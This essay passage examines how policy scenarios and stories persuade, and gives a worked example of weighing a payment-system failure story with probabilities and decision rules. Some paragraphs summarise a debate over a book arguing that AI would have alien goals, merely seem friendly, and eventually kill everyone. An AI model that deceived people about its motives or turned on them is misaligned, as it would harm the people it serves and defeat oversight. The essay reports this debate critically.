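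Kokotajlo's team avoided part of this by publishing probabilities alongside the story, but people may still recall the plot as something that happened.

Yudkowsky was once defending the powers of a character in a Vernor Vinge novel on the grounds that the man had lost most of his equipment, when he realised he was treating fiction as fact. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might have nothing to do with Vinge's best forecast. The same correction applies to policy scenarios. "China stole the model" becomes "Kokotajlo's team chose to have China steal the model", and the obvious next question is why they made that choice.

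### The dispute over parables

Yudkowsky has since faced a related complaint about his own book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI trained by anything like present methods would have alien goals and, once powerful enough, would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book relies on parables where it needs evidence. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and one of its three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. In the chapter with the main argument, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an invented company and its AI, but almost no research. They say this makes it hard to identify the premises or to know what would count against them.

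Parables can be unclear. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about alchemists who cannot make gold to make the point that nobody yet knows how to make a godlike AI safe. One reader thought it meant that nobody can build such an AI.

Still, Barnett and colleagues did find an argument in the book to answer. The book compares training an AI to evolution, which produced creatures with tastes that would have been hard to predict, such as a love of ice cream. They reply that natural selection can adjust only an animal's genes, while training adjusts every part of a neural network directly and so gives engineers much finer control. Their reply is substantial and addresses a real premise, and both sides can state their case without a parable.

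The best example from Barnett and colleagues is a parable used in place of evidence for a premise. Some people expect AI to improve slowly enough for engineers to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by imagining people who try to enslave young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, they will one day agree to roast their masters. Barnett and colleagues point out that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. The story depends on the assumption that people learn nothing useful while the dragons are small, which is the point in dispute.

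But Barnett and colleagues use a parable too. They compare suspicion of a friendly AI to suspicion of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office and might, in theory, be planning to poison everyone. This parable has an advantage over the one about dragons, because colleagues and cookies are real and we know that poisonings are rare. Yet it works only if an AI's friendliness is evidence of its motives in the way a colleague's is, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that on the grounds that companies train AI systems to seem friendly. Both parables leave out a premise they need, and readers can respond to either by asking for it.

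The demand for experiments can also go too far. A commenter on the essay argued that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so logical arguments about them are legitimate before anyone can observe them. This is right, but it doesn't justify using the dragons to persuade people. The critics also have an interest in the outcome. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin their essay by saying that their own critics think their work will destroy the world. That is a reason to check their account of the book, but not to reject it.

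### Are numbers and plain prose any fairer?

Defenders of emotional stories can reply that statistics distort people's judgement too. The psychologist Paul Slovic has long argued that numbers alone leave people unmoved by large losses. In a 2007 experiment he ran with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people gave more to charity after reading about one hungry girl than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. If a table of deaths produces no feeling, a story may bring readers closer to caring as much as they should.

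However, people in that experiment gave less when they read the girl's story with the statistics than when they read only her story. If their feelings had been an accurate guide, learning about millions of others should not have made them less generous. A story can overcome indifference without conveying scale, so an author who wants readers to judge the scale correctly has to include the numbers, even if they weaken the story's effect.

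The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that emotions are judgements about what matters in our lives, so they can be accurate or mistaken. Grief, for example, includes the judgement that someone important is gone. If she is right, a reader who feels nothing about a famine is misjudging how much it matters, and a story that moves the reader may correct that mistake.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every appeal to emotion is manipulative, but it leaves open which appeals are. For scenarios, it helps to distinguish how bad an event would be from how likely it is, because the appropriate amount of fear depends on both. A scene in a bread queue can accurately convey how bad hunger is. But the scene would be the same whether the chance of famine were 2 per cent or 80 per cent, so any change it makes to the reader's estimate of that chance is unjustified.

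Plain argument has rhetorical force too. The critic in the exchange about AI 2027 remarked that a restrained style can itself be a good symmetric weapon for influencing elites. Equations can impress people too. Some readers of AI 2027 were surprised to learn that its models of timing and speed had not generated the plot. Abstract prose can also hide weak assumptions, such as "regulation will keep pace", that a writer would have to spell out in a story.

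Every warning affects readers' feelings somehow, but that doesn't justify using whatever works. Authors are still responsible for the effects they choose. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how officials or companies present a choice, make a similar argument to excuse deliberate framing. They say it can't be manipulative to pick the form of a choice, because every choice has to appear in some form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded train who is competing for a job. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump his rival out of the door as it closes.

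A last defence of persuading people with stories is that others will do it anyway. Dahlstrom (2014), in *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences*, notes that most people get their science information from mass media, which already favour narrative. Dahlstrom and Ho (2012), in *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science*, suggest that it may be unethical for scientists to avoid stories, since that would leave the technique to people who know less. They describe how a story about a child who developed autism just after a vaccination persuaded many parents, although studies had repeatedly found no link. This is a strong reason to answer a false story with an accurate one, but not with a misleading one, because then the result depends on which side has better writers.

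### Conditions an author can meet

Dahlstrom and Ho ask three questions about any scientific story: whether its purpose is understanding or persuasion, how accurate it has to be, and whether the author should use a story at all. They leave the answers to be decided case by case, but for policy scenarios their questions lead to conditions that an author can meet.

Because a story's purpose matters, its author should first say whether it is meant to show that the outcome is possible, plausible, probable or worth preparing for. According to Dahlstrom and Ho, someone who wants to help people understand an issue might follow a neutral character, or several who disagree, and show the values on each side. Someone who wants to persuade might choose a hero who already holds the preferred view or comes to hold it. By that description, *Europe 2031*, whose heroine cannot get her colleagues to take AI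 seriously, is built to persuade. That is acceptable if readers know it, and the “Europe 2031” website does say that the aim was for people to take the story seriously.

Persuasion is also easier to justify when people already agree on the goal. Dahlstrom and Ho borrow an example from the political scientist Roger Pielke. People in the path of a tornado all want to escape and only need to know how, whereas better science cannot settle a dispute about abortion. Hardly anyone wants an AI catastrophe either, but people disagree about whether one is coming and what they should give up to avoid it, so an author cannot assume that opponents are simply uninformed.

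The question about accuracy leads to two conditions. One is that readers must be able to tell evidence from invention. A writer can mark the steps that rest on data, give the sources outside the story and admit which events are there to keep the plot moving. Some inaccuracy is still harmless, such as an explanation of how ethanol is made in which yeast waits for the right temperature to eat its lunch of sugar. Fiction can even describe the future more accurately than a true story from today, because it can show what life would be like after the seas have risen.

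The author of a scenario should also disclose how likely they think its events are. Dahlstrom and Ho give the example of someone who refuses a vaccination and then catches polio. Even if every detail were true, the story would mislead readers about what usually happens to unvaccinated people. A worst-case scenario has the same problem, so its author should give a probability for the outcome as well as for the exact plot.

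Authors should disclose their interests too. Readers know that a press officer is promoting her employer, but they expect a scientist to be objective, and a scientist who tells a persuasive story can take advantage of that. Dahlstrom and Ho quote an American regulator's principle from 1963 that listeners "are entitled to know by whom they are being persuaded". For a scenario, that means naming the funders, any investments that would gain from the story, and any policy the author supported before writing it.

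Finally, a story should remain persuasive once the reader knows how it works. Dahlstrom and Ho report that stories persuade people much less when the intention to persuade becomes obvious, but help them understand a subject just as well. A writer can test a story by imagining notes in the margin that explain each choice, such as "I put a child here because you will find the famine easier to picture." A reader might well accept that note, but the story would no longer persuade if a note said "I left out my estimate because it would reassure you."

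The test is imperfect in both directions. People sometimes resist a sound message just because they dislike being told what to think, so a loss of persuasiveness does not prove that the author did anything wrong. Pressure also often works even when people recognize it. The member of parliament can see what the campaigner is trying to do with the letter and still give in. The test is therefore useful against trickery, but an author also has to leave readers free to disagree without suffering for it.

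### When an honest label fails

An author can disclose everything and still leave readers with a false impression. Many people took the year in AI 2027's title for the team's central estimate. Kokotajlo later explained that the first footnote on the website gave his median date as 2028, and that he had also mentioned it in an interview. He had not expected people to make such a big deal of it.

A bigger footnote might not have helped much. Citrini put its disclaimer in the preface, and people still debated whether the memo had moved the market. Dahlstrom and Ho cite research in which vivid examples distorted people's sense of a risk even when they read in the same text that the risk was low. They also report that readers rarely reject a story completely, even when they think much of it is inaccurate.

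By Mills's standard, the AI 2027 team did not manipulate anyone, because it disclosed the later date and did not foresee the confusion. But once authors know how readers are misreading a story, they can no longer say that the label is enough. The harm here was probably small, since a one-year difference hardly changes what a government should do.

A misleading probability can matter far more. Suppose the grain reserves would cost $30 million and prevent a $100 million loss if the drought story came true. They are worth buying, on average, if the chance of that is above 30 per cent. The campaigner thinks it is 26 per cent. If he prints that figure on the first page and the member still finishes the story believing the chance is about 60 per cent, she will vote for reserves that, by his own estimate, are not worth their cost.

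He could find out whether this is likely before he sends the story by giving a labelled draft to 50 people, then asking how likely they think the events are and how likely they think he considers them. If they remember his estimate of 26 per cent but believe 60 per cent themselves, a clearer label won't solve the problem. He will have to change the story, perhaps by adding an equally vivid ending in which the government buys grain elsewhere and survives, and then test it again.

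## How should a policymaker or citizen weigh a scenario against an argument?

An author can test a story on 50 people before releasing it. Someone who receives the story has to check it herself, usually alone and in a hurry. These steps work for most policy scenarios:

1. Rewrite the story as premises and a conclusion.
2. Mark the critical assumptions.
3. Estimate how likely each one is, supposing that the earlier ones have come true.
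4. Add other routes to the same outcome.
5. Compare the total with base rates, meaning how often such things happen, and with forecasts by people who had no part in the story.
6. Work out how likely the outcome must be before a precaution is worth its cost.

The first five steps concern what to believe, and the last concerns what to do.

### Taking a story apart

In an invented story about a small country, the company that runs the national payment system installs a software update one Monday in March. The update scrambles the system's records, and the backup site copies them within seconds. An engineer had warned her boss about this in January. By Wednesday the cash machines are empty and supermarkets are turning people away. Friday's wages do not arrive, a crowd breaks into a food warehouse, and the head of the central bank resigns. Cards work again the following Monday. The author puts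 the loss at $100 million and wants the government to spend $5 million on offline card terminals and a reserve of banknotes as a fallback.

A minister who reads this can cross out each event in turn and check whether the conclusion still follows. Without the engineer's warning, the break-in or the resignation, people still cannot make payments for a week. If the backup site works, there is no crisis. The unpaid wages make the failure more expensive but no more likely, so they belong in the estimate of the loss.

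Planners use a similar test on their own plans. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a guide to a method developed at RAND, tells them to look for assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and vulnerable. The Lateral Lens' *Assumption-Based Planning* explains that an assumption is important if the plan would change significantly were it false. The length of the failure is important in this sense, because the minister would have much less reason to buy a fallback if cards were sure to work again within two days.

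Four premises remain, and the minister estimates each over the next five years.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| A technical fault stops the payment system | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The backup site fails too | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Engineers need at least a week to repair it | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Shops and banks find no other way to take payments | 0.8 | 0.04 |

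The estimate for the repair may look high because the minister has to imagine a fault that has already ruined the backup. Such a fault would take much longer to repair than an ordinary one, which engineers might fix within hours.

The story's route to a week without payments has a 4 per cent chance of happening. Under the conjunction rule, adding the break-in and the resignation to the calculation could only have lowered that figure, but the danger would have been the same.

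### Other routes and outside estimates

An attack could also make the payment system fail. The Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack* describes the companies that run Britain's critical financial networks as high-profile targets. Payments could also stop in a wider breakdown, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes an official scenario in which financial systems shut down along with communications, transport and emergency services.

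Some storytellers deliberately leave the cause open. PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* reports that a Bank of England official described an early-morning call from the head of a payments firm whose systems were down. It was not yet clear whether the cause was a cyberattack, bad weather at a data centre or a botched IT project. Such a story covers several possible causes, but it gives readers less to check.

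Before reading the invented story, the minister had considered attacks and power cuts, and put the chance of a week-long failure at 4 per cent. She had never thought of a bad update that spreads to the backup. Adding this route, also at 4 per cent, raises her estimate to 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.04, or about 8 per cent.

The minister can then look for outside figures in Britain's register of national emergencies, since her own country publishes none. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after experts have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Officials estimate the chance of that scenario occurring within five years for accidents and within two years for deliberate attacks.

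The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) puts the chance of a technological failure at a critical financial network at more than 25 per cent. This is far above the minister's 8 per cent, but it refers to a different event. In the Cabinet Office's *Technological failure at a UK critical financial market infrastructure*, the failure goes beyond what the firm can tolerate, but the scenario doesn't specify how long the failure lasts. The figure is useful only for the minister's first premise, and even there it is vague, because it could mean 30 per cent or 90 per cent.

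The register gives a major retail bank's systems a 1 to 5 per cent chance of failing. The Cabinet Office's *Technological failure at a systemically important retail bank* describes a partial outage that lasts two days after the initial breakdown. The estimate is for a failure at one bank, so the minister cannot use it as a base rate for a week-long national failure either.

The register puts the likelihood of cyberattacks on infrastructure at 5 to 25 per cent over two years. This also has to be converted to five years, and comes to about 12 to 51 per cent if the risk stays constant. But that range is an average for several kinds of target, and most attacks on infrastructure would not stop a country's payments for a week.

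The Record, a news site, reported the same figure of more than 25 per cent from the 2023 edition. Two editions of one government's register are not independent forecasts, so their agreement adds little evidence. In the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), 42 per cent of respondents rated the likelihood of a high-impact event in the British financial system over the next one to three years as "high". That figure is the share of respondents who chose "high", not the probability of such an event. The question also covered any kind of financial crisis.

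Past rates may be a poor guide if the threat is changing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) covers cyber risk to financial firms in its chapter on advanced AI. Given the outside figures, 8 per cent looks reasonable, but none of them tests it closely.

### When does a precaution pay?

The minister now believes a week-long failure is twice as likely as she thought, but she can't decide from that alone whether to buy the fallback.

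Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss if the event happens, e the fraction of the loss that the precaution removes, and p the probability of the event. On average, the precaution saves p × e × L. It pays when that is more than C, or when:

p > C / (eL)

The fallback costs $5 million and would halve a loss of $100 million, so the threshold is 5 / (0.5 × 100), or 10 per cent.

| Chance of a week-long failure | Average saving | Cost | Buy the fallback? |
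|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $2 million | $5 million | No |
| 8% | $4 million | $5 million | No |
| 12% | $6 million | $5 million | Yes |

A story that raises her estimate from 4 to 8 per cent should not change her decision about the fallback, but one that raises it to 12 per cent should.

Since 8 per cent is close to the threshold, she should check whether one more fact could move her estimate across it. Her estimate for the backup site averages two possibilities. She thinks there is a one in three chance that the backup runs the same software as the main site and receives the same updates. If so, she would put its chance of failing at 0.4, and otherwise at 0.1. The total chance of a week-long failure would then be about 12 per cent if the sites share software and 6 per cent if they do not. One call to the operator would tell her which is true, and therefore whether to buy the fallback. By the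 same arithmetic, she should be willing to pay up to about $280,000 for the answer.

The size of a loss needs as much care as its probability. In cyber risk, a few severe cases account for much of the damage. The UK government's *The value of resilience* estimates that the worst cyber loss in a hundred would cost a mid-sized financial firm more than £230 million and a large one nearly £466 million, while in many years firms may lose nothing significant.

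Suppose nine out of ten week-long payment failures would cost $50 million and the tenth would cost $550 million. The average loss, $100 million, is the figure to use in the formula. If the minister used the typical loss of $50 million, her threshold would rise to 20 per cent and she would refuse a fallback that was worth buying. If she used $550 million because the story described the worst case in detail, her threshold would fall below 2 per cent and she would buy the fallback far too readily.

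The formula also treats ten losses of $10 million as equal to one of $100 million. A country that could not recover from the larger loss can reasonably pay more to avoid it, just as households buy insurance that costs more than it returns on average.

### Why unlikely events can justify cheap preparation

The minister could write an emergency plan and rehearse it for a day with banks and supermarkets. If this cost $200,000 and reduced the loss by 10 per cent, the threshold would be 0.2 / (0.1 × 100), or 2 per cent. She thought the chance was 4 per cent before she read the story, so the plan was already worth making. The story would still have helped if it prompted her to make a plan she had neglected.

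A precaution may also help in other emergencies. The UK government maintains stockpiles and expert response teams because many disasters have the same consequences, such as disrupted essential services. If the offline terminals would also help when a single large bank fails, the minister should count that benefit too. If such a failure has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would cost $40 million, and the terminals would prevent 60 per cent of that loss, the extra expected saving is $1.2 million. Added to the saving of about $4 million from the national case, this just exceeds the fallback's cost, even at 8 per cent.

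Low cost alone doesn't justify a plan, though. A thousand such plans would cost $200 million, and many would be for disasters with far less than a 2 per cent chance of happening.

### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

The minister's advisers might accept all four premises but disagree about the probabilities. Suppose the least worried adviser estimates them at 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the most worried at 0.7, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With the same 4 per cent for other routes, their totals are about 5 and 21 per cent, on either side of the 10 per cent threshold.

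Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for disputes like this. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask what people can do now to serve their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They look for a policy that does acceptably well in many plausible futures, even if another policy would do better in the most likely one.

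*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes an alternative to planning around a single best estimate. An analyst uses a computer model to test a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. She looks for what the failures have in common, changes the policy to deal with them, and runs the model again. Decision-makers then compare what each version costs and what it protects against.

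For the payment system, the analyst could vary the length of the failure, the share of shoppers who carry cash, and the number of offline terminals that work. She might find that the country copes without the fallback unless a failure lasts more than four days and fewer than a fifth of shoppers carry cash. The advisers could then measure how many people carry cash and work on shortening repairs, instead of arguing about one overall probability.

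The minister could also adopt a policy that changes with events. She might pay for separate backup software now and buy the terminals only if cash use falls below a fifth. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve" that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive.

The method suits problems where the past is a poor guide. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, apply it to water planning because rivers and rainfall appear no longer to follow the patterns planners have relied on. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in climate policy. Policymakers therefore have good reason not to wait for a forecast that may never come. But if the minister's country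 had decades of records on payment failures, she would be foolish to ignore them.

### Choosing the smallest possible regret

Minimax regret is a simpler rule that needs no model and no probabilities. For each policy, the minister finds the future in which she would regret it most. She then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The table gives the total cost of each policy in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets. A two-day failure costs $20 million, and the fallback halves that cost too.

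| Policy | No serious failure (the warning is wrong) | Two-day failure | Week-long failure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the fallback | 5 (5) | 15 (0) | 55 (0) | 5 |
| Do not buy it | 0 (0) | 20 (5) | 100 (45) | 45 |

The rule favours buying. The table has to include the column in which the warning is wrong, because buying looks worse only there. *Europe 2031* left out the equivalent future, in which its own plan would look worse.

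The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't account for how likely each future is. If the only futures are no failure and a week-long failure, minimax regret gives the same answer as the threshold formula with p set at 50 per cent. A minister who followed the rule would buy the fallback even if the chance of a failure were one in a million.

Whoever chooses the futures can also determine the answer. Offline terminals cannot check whether a customer has money, so a sceptic might add a future in which no failure occurs but criminals exploit the new terminals and steal $60 million. In that future, buying would cost $65 million and not buying would cost nothing, so the largest regret from buying rises to $65 million. The largest regret from not buying is still $45 million, so the rule now favours not buying.

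Adding even a policy that nobody would choose can reverse the result. Suppose someone proposes scrapping the country's emergency arrangements, which would save $50 million if nothing went wrong but be disastrous in a week-long failure. Adding this option to the original table raises the best result with no failure to a gain of $50 million. The largest regret becomes $55 million for buying the fallback and $50 million for not buying it. The rule therefore switches to not buying, although the fallback is as good as before.

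Robust decision making has some of the same problems. As with CSIS's Taiwan games, the share of computer runs in which a policy succeeds is not its probability of success. Letting people who disagree choose the futures together makes it harder to rig the result, but they may all overlook the same possibility.

Both methods are still useful for finding the future the decision depends on, which in this case is the one with the $60 million fraud. The minister should ask how the fraud would work and whether a low spending limit on each offline card would prevent it. If nobody can describe a believable way for criminals to steal that much, she can give that future little weight. She is still judging probability, but on a much narrower question than the one the advisers were arguing about.

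### What a minister should request

After reading the story, the minister should ask her staff for a page that contains:

- the conclusion, the critical assumptions and the author's probability for the outcome, rather than for the exact plot
- an estimate from someone who neither wrote the story nor would sell the fallback
- the cost of the fallback, the average loss, and the share of that loss it would remove
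- the result of buying it if the warning is wrong

She should also ask the operator whether its two sites share software and how much disruption it could withstand. The Bank of England requires something similar. According to PYMNTS, it asks firms to identify which services could threaten financial stability and to state how much disruption those services could experience before threatening it, a limit the Bank calls an "impact tolerance".

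If the operator's limit is two days, the minister can ask the operator to rebuild the system from clean records in a drill. If the drill takes five days, there is a problem to fix whether the chance of a real failure is 5 or 21 per cent. The Cabinet Office scenario suggests that the backup deserves this attention, because recovery would depend on "a very robust dual site" and there would be few other channels.

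A policymaker or citizen who played a game instead of reading a story should also ask for the rules and the players' reasons for their decisions. If the script kept the system down for a week, they will learn more about repair times from a drill than from another game.

If the minister decides to wait, she should name the events that would make her reconsider. Dewar calls these "signposts", and pairs them with "shaping actions", which help to keep an assumption true, and "hedging actions", which prepare for its failure. A sharp fall in cash use could be a signpost. Separating the software at the two sites would be a shaping action, and buying the terminals would be a hedging action.

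### What a citizen can check in ten minutes

A citizen has no staff and cannot order a drill, but she can take two minutes to write the story's conclusion in one sentence, with a date, and list the two or three events it depends on. In another two minutes, she can check whether the author gives a probability for the story and discloses funders and financial interests, as a fair author will.

She should spend the next four minutes checking one critical assumption against a source unconnected to the author. In Britain she could search the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which is free online. She should check that the event in the register has the same length, scale and time period as the one in the story. In the last two minutes she can search for the story's title with the word "criticism" to see whether anyone disputes that assumption.

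This will not give her a precise probability, but she may not need one. Keeping $100 in cash at home for five years would cost her about $20 in lost interest. If the cash would spare her $400 worth of trouble during a week without cards, keeping it is worthwhile when the chance of such a week in those five years is above 5 per cent. At 8 per cent, she should keep the cash even though the minister should not buy the fallback. Some precautions cost nothing, such as writing important phone numbers on paper, which the UK government recommends.

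She would need a better estimate to decide whether to support the $5 million fallback. She can ask her member of parliament whether the two sites run the same software.
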